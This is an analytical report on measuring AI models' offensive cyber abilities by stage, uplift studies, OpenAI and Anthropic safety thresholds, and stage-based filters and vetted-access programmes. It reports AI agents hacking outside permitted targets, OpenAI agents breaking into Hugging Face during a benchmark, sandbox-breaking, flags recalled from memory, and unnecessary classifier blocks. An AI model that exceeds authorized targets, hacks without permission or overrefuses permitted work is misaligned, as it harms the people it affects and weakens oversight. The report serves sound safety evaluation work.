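A small experiment by the security company Forescout shows how easily the choice of tasks can change which stage looks harder. In 2026, Forescout asked eight models to find bugs in two short pieces of code and to complete two simple exploit tasks. All eight solved both bug-finding tasks, but four solved the first exploit task and two solved the second, so exploit writing looked much harder.

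Forescout then asked the same models to find a serious flaw in OpenNDS, a real program that manages logins to public Wi-Fi networks. Only three of the eight models succeeded, in a total of five of the 40 runs. Finding a flaw now looked harder than writing a simple exploit. Forescout used few tasks and sells security products, but the problem applies to comparisons between stages in general. A test of finding flaws and a test of exploiting them can differ in difficulty even if they are equally long and use similar software.

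Agents also receive different hints about the flaw, ranging from none in CyberGym-E2E to the patch itself in ExploitBench. These hints change the scores by an unknown amount.

Unexploitable flaws also lower the exploit scores. If about 65 percent of ExploitGym's flaws are exploitable, GPT-5.4 succeeded on about 9 percent of those, compared with 6 percent of all the flaws. The correction is the same for every model, so it doesn't change the 4.5-fold ratio. But comparing GPT-5.4's 67.9 percent for finding flaws with its uncorrected 6 percent for exploiting them would misleadingly suggest that it was 11 times better at finding.

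An oracle can also count a success that did not come from the ability being tested. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the solver proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag. Depending on the benchmark, only 62 to 87 percent of the retrieved flags could be traced to a real exploit in the records.

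Counting only those cases lowered each model's score by 17 to 23 percent and changed the order of the models. Most of the other successes weren't necessarily cheating. Of 127 flags that first appeared in an agent's reasoning, reviewers judged that the agent had worked out 115 and recalled nine from training. Working out a flag shows some skill, though perhaps not the one the challenge was meant to test.

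Memorization may affect some stages more than others, since exploits for famous browser flaws have public write-ups and most fuzzing crashes don't. Milner and colleagues cite a study in which agents solved 14.4 percent of reused challenges but only 6.3 percent of those in live competitions. The evidence of memorization in CyberGym-E2E is weaker and inconclusive. GPT-5.2 completed 21.7 percent of tasks whose flaws were public before its training data ended and 13.0 percent of later ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

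Once a model gets a perfect score on a benchmark, as GPT-6 Astra did on ExploitBench, the benchmark can't measure further improvement. If the tests for one stage reach this limit before the tests for other stages, progress at that stage seems to stop.

The time a human expert would need for each task could serve as a common scale for the different stages. The UK's AI Security Institute already uses this measure for cybersecurity as a whole. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of task leading models could complete with 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling every eight months.

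Separate estimates for finding, confirming and exploiting would allow a much better comparison. They would still depend on the token limit, which the institute set at 2.5 million for each model. It would also be hard to estimate how long an expert would need for open-ended bug finding, since nobody knows in advance how long an undiscovered flaw will take to find.

### People with and without AI

None of these benchmarks measures uplift, because none has people attempt the same tasks with and without an agent. A few studies of people do measure uplift, but they don't divide the work into the four stages.

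*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest randomized trial, which the research organization RAND ran for the UK institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The trial assigned 157 people to work with or without AI on three simulated attacks, which covered networks, operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Differences in how many people completed an attack with and without AI were generally not statistically significant.

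On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical skills. Novices gained most on the opening questions, which may mean that AI helped them get started more than it helped with the rest. Almost nobody in either group finished the harder attacks, so those attacks provide little evidence about uplift. Refusals also interfered, as half of the people with AI met at least one.

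The results soon became out of date. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that when RAND later gave the same challenges to Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the models solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The operator showed no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung. One model benefited from progress that another had left on the target, so some of the times and costs may be too low. Even so, a novice who could barely start these challenges in 2025 could have handed them to an agent by April 2026.

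The more recent *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that access to an AI agent clearly improved people's performance in penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The study paired 40 people by their experience of penetration testing and gave everyone eight hours to test the same simulated company network. One person in each pair could use Claude Code with a DeepSeek model. The researchers also ran the agent alone once.

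| | People without AI | People with AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of valid findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Got a finding on the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Acted outside the permitted targets | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |

The agent alone had more findings than the average person in either group, but it never reached the internal network. More than four times as many people reached it with AI as without, while the average number of findings was 2.7 times as high. If the study had measured only automation, internal access would have looked like the part where AI contributed least, even though the uplift was larger there than for findings. However, the agent's result comes from a single run, and the best individual score in the study belonged to someone working without AI.

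Yu and colleagues counted 1,131 human interventions to guide the agents. Of these, 31 percent came during the work that follows a first break-in, more than during any other activity.

It is still unclear whether novices or experts gain more from AI. In RAND's trial, novices seemed to gain more. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports the opposite from a competition run by the training company Hack The Box. Elite teams with AI completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks as elite teams without it, while less skilled teams did worse with AI. The company compared 120 teams that used AI with 958 that did not, but it did not assign AI at random, so the best-prepared teams may have been the ones that used it.

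Skill at directing an agent could explain some of the advantage. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that experts gave AI more technical detail, while novices' poor prompts led to errors and failed tasks. This skill matters less when a model needs almost no direction, as in RAND's second test.

### What a study of uplift by stage would need

A useful study would give each participant the correct result of the previous stage. Someone in the exploit-writing test would start with a confirmed flaw, even if they couldn't have found it. RAND's simulated attacks didn't work this way, so a participant who got stuck early could reveal little about the later steps. Aguirre and colleagues themselves recommend measuring the bottleneck tasks, where a little help could lead to many more successful attacks.

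The comparison group would need the best existing tools for each stage, including fuzzers and static analysers. Otherwise, AI would get credit for work that older software could do. The flaws would have to be new to the models. For the exploit stage, an expert would first have to show that each flaw is exploitable. Everyone would need the same time limit and the same oracle.

Such a study would also need many people. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from p to q, at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of people in each group is roughly:

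n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

A study would need about 70 people in each group to reliably detect AI raising novices' success rate from 10 to 28 percent, the same 18-point gain that RAND saw on its easiest attack. RAND had only about 78 people with AI and 78 without, before dividing them by skill, so its lack of significant results doesn't rule out substantial uplift. Testing four stages at two skill levels, with and without AI, would take about 1,100 people if each person attempted one stage, or about 280 if everyone attempted all four.

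Newer models would probably replace the ones in a study of that size before researchers finished it. The results of people working without AI would stay useful for longer, and researchers could compare new agents' results with them. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of comparison for reverse engineering, which means figuring out what a compiled program does. It reused two challenges and a scoring scheme from an earlier study of 48 people, in which AI had nearly doubled the rate at which novices understood a program but had helped experts little.

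Nine models attempted each challenge five times, with the same kinds of tools as the people. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 scored within one point out of seven of the best group of people on both challenges. The programs were small, and the agents succeeded by reading large parts of them at once. Doria and colleagues checked 4,000 real programs and found that 2 to 39 percent, depending on the type of program, were too large to fit in even a million-token context window. A human baseline for exploit writing would need to include some programs of that size, or its tasks would soon become as easy for agents as RAND's challenges did.

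## Which stages the safety frameworks' thresholds name

AI companies have to decide how to release a new model long before anyone can measure its uplift properly. Many make that decision under a safety framework, a published set of rules for testing models and responding to the results. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. A central part of many frameworks is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards.

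A model could become excellent at writing exploits without crossing a company's safety threshold if the threshold covers only complete attacks. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic set most of the records in the exploit tests. OpenAI has two thresholds for cybersecurity, while Anthropic's main safety policy has none.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cybersecurity levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally ...".

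A model can also reach Critical in two ways. It could find flaws and, with no human help, build working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems". Or it could plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a general goal.

OpenAI's High threshold refers to discovery "and" exploitation, so a model that only finds bugs doesn't qualify on that ground, however many it finds. Neither does a model that only writes exploits for published flaws, since other people discovered them. OpenAI could still rate such a model High, because it introduces the two routes with "including", which makes them examples of removing a bottleneck. The wording of the Critical threshold doesn't allow this flexibility.

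The Critical threshold also leaves out some dangerous abilities. One way to reach it requires zero-day exploits, so the Windows exploits that Mythos Preview built from Microsoft's patches wouldn't count, even though they would work on any unpatched machine. The other way requires "novel" strategies. The AI-assisted attacks that Britain's NCSC reported in November used no new weaknesses, so a model could make such attacks far more common without reaching Critical. The High threshold fits that danger better because it concerns scale.

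OpenAI distinguishes its High and Critical levels by the kind of risk. High models make existing dangers significantly worse, and OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before releasing them. Critical models could introduce an unprecedented kind of attack, so the safeguards must also apply during development. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard, it must "halt further development".

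OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes High differently from the framework. It counts a model as High if it can develop working zero-day exploits for attacking well-defended systems remotely, or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. The exploit criterion is stricter than the framework's wording and comes close to Critical, while the intrusion criterion is looser because a model can help a human attacker without automating anything. OpenAI wrote this in December 2025, after its models' score on capture-the-flag challenges had risen from 27 to 76 percent in three months. It began planning as if every new model could reach High, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High.

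### The version for regulators

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It divides offensive cyber ability into three tiers. Tier 1 covers help that is no better than public resources and useful technical help with known methods of attack. Tier 2 repeats the wording of the High threshold and adds "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". Tier 3 repeats the wording of the Critical threshold.

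The document comes closer than the *Preparedness Framework* to listing the stages separately. Its examples of how AI could make attacks worse are "automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use, and attack scaling". Triage is the only one of the four stages missing from that list.

OpenAI's two documents define serious harm differently. The one for regulators includes any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the *Preparedness Framework* reserves "severe harm" for death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The dollar thresholds differ more than a hundredfold, but both documents describe the highest capability level in the same words. A description of what a model can do is therefore only a rough guide to how much damage OpenAI expects.

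The table shows which stages a model has to master to meet each part of OpenAI's wording.

| Threshold | Static bug finding | Dynamic triage | Exploit development | Weaponization and use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, through discovery and exploitation | Required | Implied | Required | Partly: the flaws must matter in real operations |
| High, through whole operations | Not always needed | Not always needed | Not always needed | Required |
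| Critical, through zero-day exploits | Required | Implied | Required | Partly: the exploits must work on real, hardened systems |
| Critical, through novel attacks | Not always needed | Not always needed | Not always needed | Required |

The whole-operation routes don't always require an exploit, because an attacker may get in with stolen passwords.

Neither of OpenAI's thresholds mentions triage. A model that could confirm and rank bugs perfectly, but do nothing else, would cross neither. That seems reasonable, since this ability mostly helps maintainers. But if agents do add most to triage, as the second position holds, the thresholds are not designed to measure their main contribution.

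### How Astra reached Critical

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. It had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. The results were a few days old, and OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before.

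| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical, and paused internal Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements |
| August 18 | Announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*; its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted a large training run under new safety and security requirements |
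| September 1 | Designated Astra as Critical |
| September 3 | Released Astra |

The 25 days between the first warning and the designation follow from how OpenAI uses its tests. According to its document for regulators, some automated tests can show that a model is below a threshold, but a high score can't prove that the model has reached it. After a high score, the company looks for other evidence, such as assessments by human experts. The document also says that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had reached it.

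By September 1 that evidence included Astra's exploit benchmark results and the expert-led attacks on a browser and an operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". This conclusion restates the zero-day route. In the announcement, OpenAI did not rely on evidence that Astra could plan and carry out novel attacks on whole networks.

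On a strict reading, the evidence falls a little short of the threshold. The expert-led attacks covered one browser and one operating system, which may not count as "many". Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 programs like those OpenAI uses internally, but it solved none of Irregular's seven elite challenges. The claim that nobody was "guiding each step" is also weaker than the framework's "without human intervention". In the browser test, people intervened when they noticed that the build lacked some defences and asked Astra to adapt its exploit.

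OpenAI still had good reason to designate the model. The framework gives no number for "many", and waiting until a model had broken into a dozen critical systems would defeat the purpose of a warning. But the threshold leaves so much to the company's judgment that another developer with the same results could have defended a rating of High.

### What OpenAI paused

It's hard to tell how much of August's disruption the threshold caused, because OpenAI was also responding to a security failure. Its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while running the ExploitGym benchmark. OpenAI attributes a two-week pause in some training, including part of Astra's, to that incident, although Astra was not one of the models responsible.

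Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that many research tasks involving Astra or cybersecurity were still on hold on August 18. OpenAI continued smaller-scale work on the model under stricter controls, though it was still holding back some small experimental runs on September 1.

Whether this was consistent with the "halt further development" rule depends on when the rule began to apply. If it applied from August 7, OpenAI needed adequate standards in place before continuing any development. If it applied from the designation on September 1, it had almost no effect, because the company had already decided that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the launch two days later.

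A developer that chooses the date of its own designation can thus finish the safeguards first and declare the threshold reached afterwards. OpenAI deserves some credit for making its doubts public 25 days early and restricting work on Astra at that point. Its rules would be easier to check if they explicitly tied those restrictions to a "cannot rule out" finding, because outsiders would then know what had to stop that day.

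### Anthropic's policy without a cyber threshold

None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 8, 2026) concerns finding or exploiting software flaws. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for novel ones. The third concerns AI systems that people rely on so heavily that the systems could sabotage important work. The fourth concerns AI that can automate research in fields such as energy, weapons development and AI itself.

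Anthropic's policy never had a formal threshold for cyber operations. Earlier versions listed them as a capability under "active assessment", but Anthropic removed that listing in version 3.0, in February 2026, without giving a reason. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may have come to see such risks as unlikely to end in catastrophe. The policy does set a very high bar, since Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. Anthropic covers legal requirements, including those of SB 53, in separate documents, so it may have rules on cyber risk elsewhere.

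Six weeks after removing those references, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners because of what the model could do with software flaws. The policy did not require this but allowed it. Five days before Project Glasswing began, version 3.1 of the policy clarified that the company may take steps such as pausing development whenever it thinks fit, even if none of its written commitments apply (Anthropic, 2026).

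Anthropic's later decisions followed the same pattern. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's reading of that report, notes that Anthropic held back Mythos 5 from general release because of its offensive ability, although the report has no chapter, rating or threshold for cyber. The blog judges that cyber influenced the report more than any other subject.

The first threat model in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is misalignment in high-stakes settings, meaning harm from a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low", mainly because of a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which 10 of 122 runs involved unauthorized action against real targets. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" and raised the rating as a precaution.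 The policy therefore covers a model that hacks without permission, but it has no equivalent category for a model that hacks because a criminal asked it to.

On November 30, Anthropic delayed another model by six weeks. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company's tools for detecting misuse were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models need. Amodei also worried that the model might take unauthorized actions such as hacking, and limited employees' use of it. Anthropic could extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

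### Rules against discretion

A company can act early without a threshold, as Anthropic did when it restricted Mythos Preview in April. A developer using OpenAI's wording might have rated the model only High at the time, because much of the published evidence about its exploits concerned known flaws, which don't count towards OpenAI's Critical threshold.

A formal threshold can discourage a company from being honest about whether a model has crossed it. Williams and Freund describe this as one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy. Under the old version, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force the company into very expensive safeguards or a pause. OpenAI's "halt further development" rule creates the same incentive not to declare a crossing.

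Outsiders can't predict how a company will use its discretion or hold it to a particular choice. Readers of Anthropic's policy in March could not have known from it that the company would restrict a model for its hacking ability in April, and they can't tell from the current version how capable the next model must be to be restricted too. A company under more commercial pressure could leave a similar model unrestricted without breaking any rule. Williams and Freund make a related complaint about the policy's new reporting system, in which Anthropic largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

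Anthropic has begun to address that complaint by giving some outside evaluators, including METR, "employee-like access" to its models, as CyberScoop reports. Amodei has also suggested that Congress let a federal AI centre decide when a pause is necessary. The centre would need some standard for that decision, which again raises the question of what a threshold should measure.

### One stage, the whole attack or uplift

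A threshold on a single stage is the easiest to test. A company can give an agent a fixed set of flaws, leave the defences on and count the working exploits, and other people can repeat the test. It can also give an early warning. For attacks that need a new exploit, the overall success rate is the product of the rates at the four stages, so it can never exceed the lowest of them:

P ≤ min(p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄)

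Suppose an agent succeeds 90 percent of the time at finding flaws, 90 percent at confirming them, 60 percent at exploiting them and 70 percent at making the exploits usable. A company with a 50 percent threshold for exploit writing would have to act, but one with the same threshold for the whole attack would not, because the four rates multiply to only 34 percent. If all four rates were equal, each would have to reach 84 percent for the overall rate to reach 50 percent.

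A threshold that names only one stage could name the wrong one. For example, a threshold on bug finding would restrict models that mainly help maintainers, while one on exploit writing would not cover agents that break into networks with exposed passwords.

Supporters of a whole-attack threshold answer that complete attacks are the ones that hurt people. An agent that writes excellent exploits but alerts every defender may do little damage. This approach also avoids guessing which stage holds attackers back. But the result depends heavily on the simulated network, and most test networks have had no defenders. It also depends on the number of attempts. In the example, allowing two independent attempts instead of one would raise the chance of at least one success from 34 to 56 percent, enough to cross the threshold.

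Both kinds of threshold measure what an agent does alone, which critics of OpenAI's wording see as a serious gap. In 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the High threshold requires "automating", although AI might make human attackers far more effective before it automates their work. A later study by Yu and colleagues supports this concern, since their agent helped many people reach an internal network that the agent did not reach alone.

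OpenAI uses uplift for biology, where a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The cybersecurity thresholds include no such comparison. Tier 2 in the document for regulators mentions uplift but defines it in terms of automation, so OpenAI could apply that tier without testing people.

The fixed date in the biology threshold keeps a company from missing gains that build up over several models. Suppose a company acts when a model makes attackers 10 times as productive, and each new model makes them three times as productive as the last one did. If the company compared each model only with its predecessor, no model would reach the threshold, even though the third would make attackers 27 times as productive (3 × 3 × 3) as they were with the original tools.

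An uplift threshold also has to specify whose uplift counts and how to measure it. Raising novices' success rate from 0.1 to 1 percent is a tenfold gain but adds only nine successes per 1,000 attempts, while doubling experts' rate from 40 to 80 percent adds 400. Measuring either gain takes large studies of people.

The same critic gives a reason not to worry too much about late thresholds. If a company offers a model only through its own servers, small-scale misuse will probably appear first, and the company can then withdraw the model. This argument is reasonable for gradual harms, such as a growing number of ordinary break-ins, but weaker for a sudden attack on critical systems. It fails for models with downloadable weights, because nobody can recall them.

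### When each rule would have applied

The evidence from 2024 to 2026 allows a rough test of these arguments. The cut-offs in the table are hypothetical, and hindsight makes it easy to choose ones that look sensible.

| Hypothetical rule | Result that meets it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Bug finding: discovers an unknown flaw in heavily tested software | Google's Big Sleep, in SQLite | By November 2024 |
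| Triage: reproduces more than half of CyberGym's flaws | Claude Opus 4.6, with 74 percent | By February 2026, when Anthropic had the model |
| Exploit writing: full exploits for a third of ExploitBench's flaws | Mythos Preview, with 18 of 41 | Model launched in April 2026; results in May |
| Whole attack, no defenders: completes The Last Ones at least once | Mythos Preview, in three of 10 attempts | Model launched in April 2026 |
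| Whole attack, stronger controls: completes Zero Energy in most runs | GPT-6 Astra, in 11 runs | Model released in September 2026; results on December 1 |
| Uplift: a clear gain in a controlled study of people | Yu and colleagues' penetration-testing study | 2026, after RAND's larger trial had found no clear overall gain |
| Real harm: a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks | The NCSC's report | November 2026 |

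The bug-finding rule would have applied too early to distinguish Mythos Preview from much weaker models. Developers would have faced nearly two years of restrictions, during which AI helped maintainers find many flaws. AISLE's work on OpenSSL would have met even a stricter rule, such as finding most of a major project's new vulnerabilities, by January 2026, still before exploit writing grew rapidly.

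The exploit-writing rule matches Anthropic's decision in April almost exactly, and it would have separated Mythos Preview from every publicly available model of the time. But the result depends on how the test is run. With a cut-off of half the 41 flaws, Mythos Preview would have missed it in the main test, with 18, but just passed, with 21, when Lee and Brumley added the runs with automatic prompts. A company would need to set the scaffold, the number of attempts and the budget in advance, or it could choose the result it preferred.

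A threshold applies to each developer's own models. GPT-5.5 had written no full exploits in the main ExploitBench test, so the same rule would not have applied to OpenAI until a later model. The four months between April and OpenAI's first warning about Astra therefore don't mean that OpenAI was four months late.

The whole-attack results are the most surprising. Mythos Preview met the easier version of the whole-attack rule as soon as it met the exploit-writing rule, even though the usual objection to a whole-attack rule is that it takes effect too late. GPT-5.5 also met the easier version, by finishing The Last Ones three times, although it could barely exploit V8. Attacking a weakly defended network doesn't require exploits as good as those needed for V8, so an agent can complete a long attack without being especially good at writing exploits. The objection is stronger for harder tests.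 Results from Zero Energy appeared only three months after Astra's release, and no published test has shown an agent reliably beating an alert human security team.

Uplift studies would have given the least useful warning. RAND's trial ended in January 2026 without a clear overall result, three months before newer models could solve its challenges almost unaided. A company that waited for a significant result from that trial would have concluded the danger was modest just as it was growing. Yu and colleagues did find a large gain, but their study was small.

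These dates support setting one threshold for writing exploits against current defences and a separate one for completing whole attacks. Reaching either could require a company to begin a closer assessment and restrict access in the meantime, as OpenAI partly did when it could not rule out Critical. The company could then wait for studies of people, which are slower, to help it decide whether to relax those restrictions.

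The rule based on real harm would have applied last. But many of the attackers the NCSC described were using cheap open models, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds govern only their own models. Neither company could have prevented those attacks by wording its thresholds better or acting sooner.

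## Safeguards and access rules that differ by stage

Thresholds determine when a company has to act, but a model's filters and access rules limit what users can do with it, and these already differ by stage. Anthropic and OpenAI both help the public find and fix flaws, but reserve most exploit writing for people they have vetted.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered under two names. Claude Mythos is for approved users, while Claude Fable is for everyone and has stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests and block risky ones.

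### Anthropic's four categories of use

When it redeployed Fable 5 worldwide, Anthropic published a list that sorts cybersecurity work into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, hiding from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Exploit development and weaponization, penetration testing, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
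| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, responding to incidents | Allow |

Safeguards mainly distinguish between finding flaws and exploiting them. Anthropic reasons that defenders need bug finding too much for a complete ban, but it blocks automatic exploit writing because attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report or patch. It made an exception for very complex flaws that usually only top experts can find.

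Anthropic changed this restriction in September. It lets anyone use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, according to the model's system card (the safety report released with it). The classifiers still block searches for flaws in compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more typical of attackers.

Access to source code is only a rough sign of whether a user is an attacker or a defender. Attackers can read open-source code too, while a hospital checking a supplier's software may have only the compiled version. A restriction based on source code access makes more sense against attackers who study patches to closed software. In Xiao and colleagues' Windows experiment, for example, the models had to work from compiled programs.

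When Fable 5.1's classifiers block a cybersecurity request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. The classifiers fired consistently in all of Anthropic's cyber capability tests, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives users no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does. That conclusion is reasonable for the four tests in the system card, which all involve writing exploits, but it doesn't extend to finding flaws in source code, because users are allowed to do that with Fable 5.1, the stronger model.

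Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that November's Fable 5.2 kept the block on exploit writing. Companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can also use the unrestricted model, Mythos 5.2, without special approval through a product called Claude Security. The product looks for flaws in code and tracks whether they are fixed, so these customers get the strongest model only for those tasks.

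### Who can get more access

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program loosens the filters for security professionals. Since October it has had three tiers, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Main permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Confirming and ranking flaws, malware analysis, incident response | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
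| Red Team Access | Exploit development, authorized penetration testing | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

The programme's access levels follow the stages quite closely. Everyone can look for flaws in their own source code, Defense Access adds triage, and Red Team Access adds exploit development. Anthropic requires more proof at each level. A company's own red team, the staff who attack its systems to test them, must show that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic and the US government review applications for Specialized Access together.

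Some uses, such as extortion and mass destruction of data, remain banned at every level. Anthropic also normally requires participants to let it retain their data so it can watch for misuse.

OpenAI restricts access in a similar way. On April 30, 2026, it limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders under its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, according to AppSec Santa (2026). By June, it was giving unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

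OpenAI planned to let a small group of testers use GPT-6 Astra for advanced cybersecurity work first, then more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The exploit results in its announcement of Astra's Critical rating reflect Daybreak Blue access, not the public settings, which suggests that Daybreak Blue allows exploit development.

OpenAI also has different aims for different stages in the public version. It wants to stop malicious users from writing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or carrying out complete attacks, but it calls helping defenders find and fix flaws a "central pillar" of its approach. It refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk.

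### How much the filters block

In Wang and colleagues' main ExploitGym tests, GPT-5.5 solved 120 tasks without OpenAI's default filters. In an additional test with the filters on, they blocked the model before it used any tools in 88.2 percent of the tasks, and it made no progress towards an exploit in the rest.

Anthropic tested its tiers with Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 tasks from CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of complete operations. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives the results.

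| Access | Tasks blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No special access | 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | – |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |
| No safeguards | 0 | 34 |

Red Team Access therefore gave users everything the model could do on this test, so the safety of that tier depends on whom Anthropic admits. The Defense Access result shows that the filters can usually distinguish defensive work from a complete attack. Triage is harder to distinguish from exploit development because both may start from the same crash, and CyScenarioBench doesn't test whether the filters can separate them.

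Filters also block some legitimate requests and allow some forbidden ones. On OpenAI's own set of attempts to obtain forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. Astra's refusals alone would not stop every attempt, but OpenAI has further protections in place.

The number of harmless requests that filters block is harder to measure. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests. Anthropic considers Fable 5.2's safeguards just as strong. If Anthropic is right and users made similar requests of both models, more than half of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity blocks were unnecessary.

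*Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026) describes one such interruption, in which Opus 5.5 stopped partway through a session and a weaker model took over. The classifiers examine files and search results as well as the user's messages, so people can trigger a block without asking for anything suspicious. Van de Meer applied to the verification programme the same day and got access, which suggests that the process can be quick for an individual doing defensive work.

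### What the restrictions cost defenders

The best argument against blocking exploit writing is that defenders need exploits too. Claude's ratings of how serious a flaw is often differ from maintainers' ratings. Working exploits could settle many of these differences, but the public models don't produce them.

Defense Access solves only part of this problem. It covers confirming a flaw, but a project may need to develop an exploit to find out whether an attacker could take over its users' machines, and that requires Red Team Access. Independent researchers can't apply for Red Team Access. They can use Claude to find and confirm a flaw in Chrome's V8 engine, but not to write the exploit for which Google offers its $10,000 reward.

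Small firms can apply, but those without a recognized accreditation or similar proof need at least two testers with offensive security certifications, among other evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that high demand is pushing Red Team reviews past its two-week target. It also considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that someone could compel the applicant to share its access, so competent defenders in some countries may never qualify.

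Verified access has helped some companies do this work. The security company ArmorCode joined Anthropic's programme in August and planned to use its access to examine how easily flaws can be exploited (Lagonsin, 2026, *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*). A project without its own access could rely on such firms, though this would add another party to an already slow process.

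Supporters of the restrictions can reply that a maintainer usually needs only a crash file to repair a flaw. The restrictions therefore mainly make it harder for maintainers to decide what to fix first, which matters most when there are too many flaws to fix promptly. That was the situation in October 2026, when Anthropic (2026) wrote that finding flaws was easier than ever but that cyber risk had not fallen enough.

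### What open bug finding gives attackers

Critics on the other side argue that the rules are too loose, because an attacker who can already write exploits benefits greatly from a supply of new flaws. Suppose a skilled team can exploit 20 percent of the flaws it confirms:

working exploits = confirmed flaws × share the team can exploit

If a skilled team can exploit one in five confirmed flaws, a public model that raises the team's supply from 10 flaws to 50 lets it write 10 exploits instead of two, without asking the model to write any. A novice who can't exploit any of the flaws gets no exploits from the same model. Restrictions on exploit writing therefore work best against unskilled attackers and do much less to stop a government agency or an experienced criminal group.

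Anthropic argues that defenders gain more than attackers when people find flaws and report them responsibly, and notes that the US government agrees. The scale of defensive work supports this. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic counted at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities from Project Glasswing between April and July, partly by surveying its partners. Garrity found attacks on only two of 300 published flaws credited to Anthropic or Glasswing.

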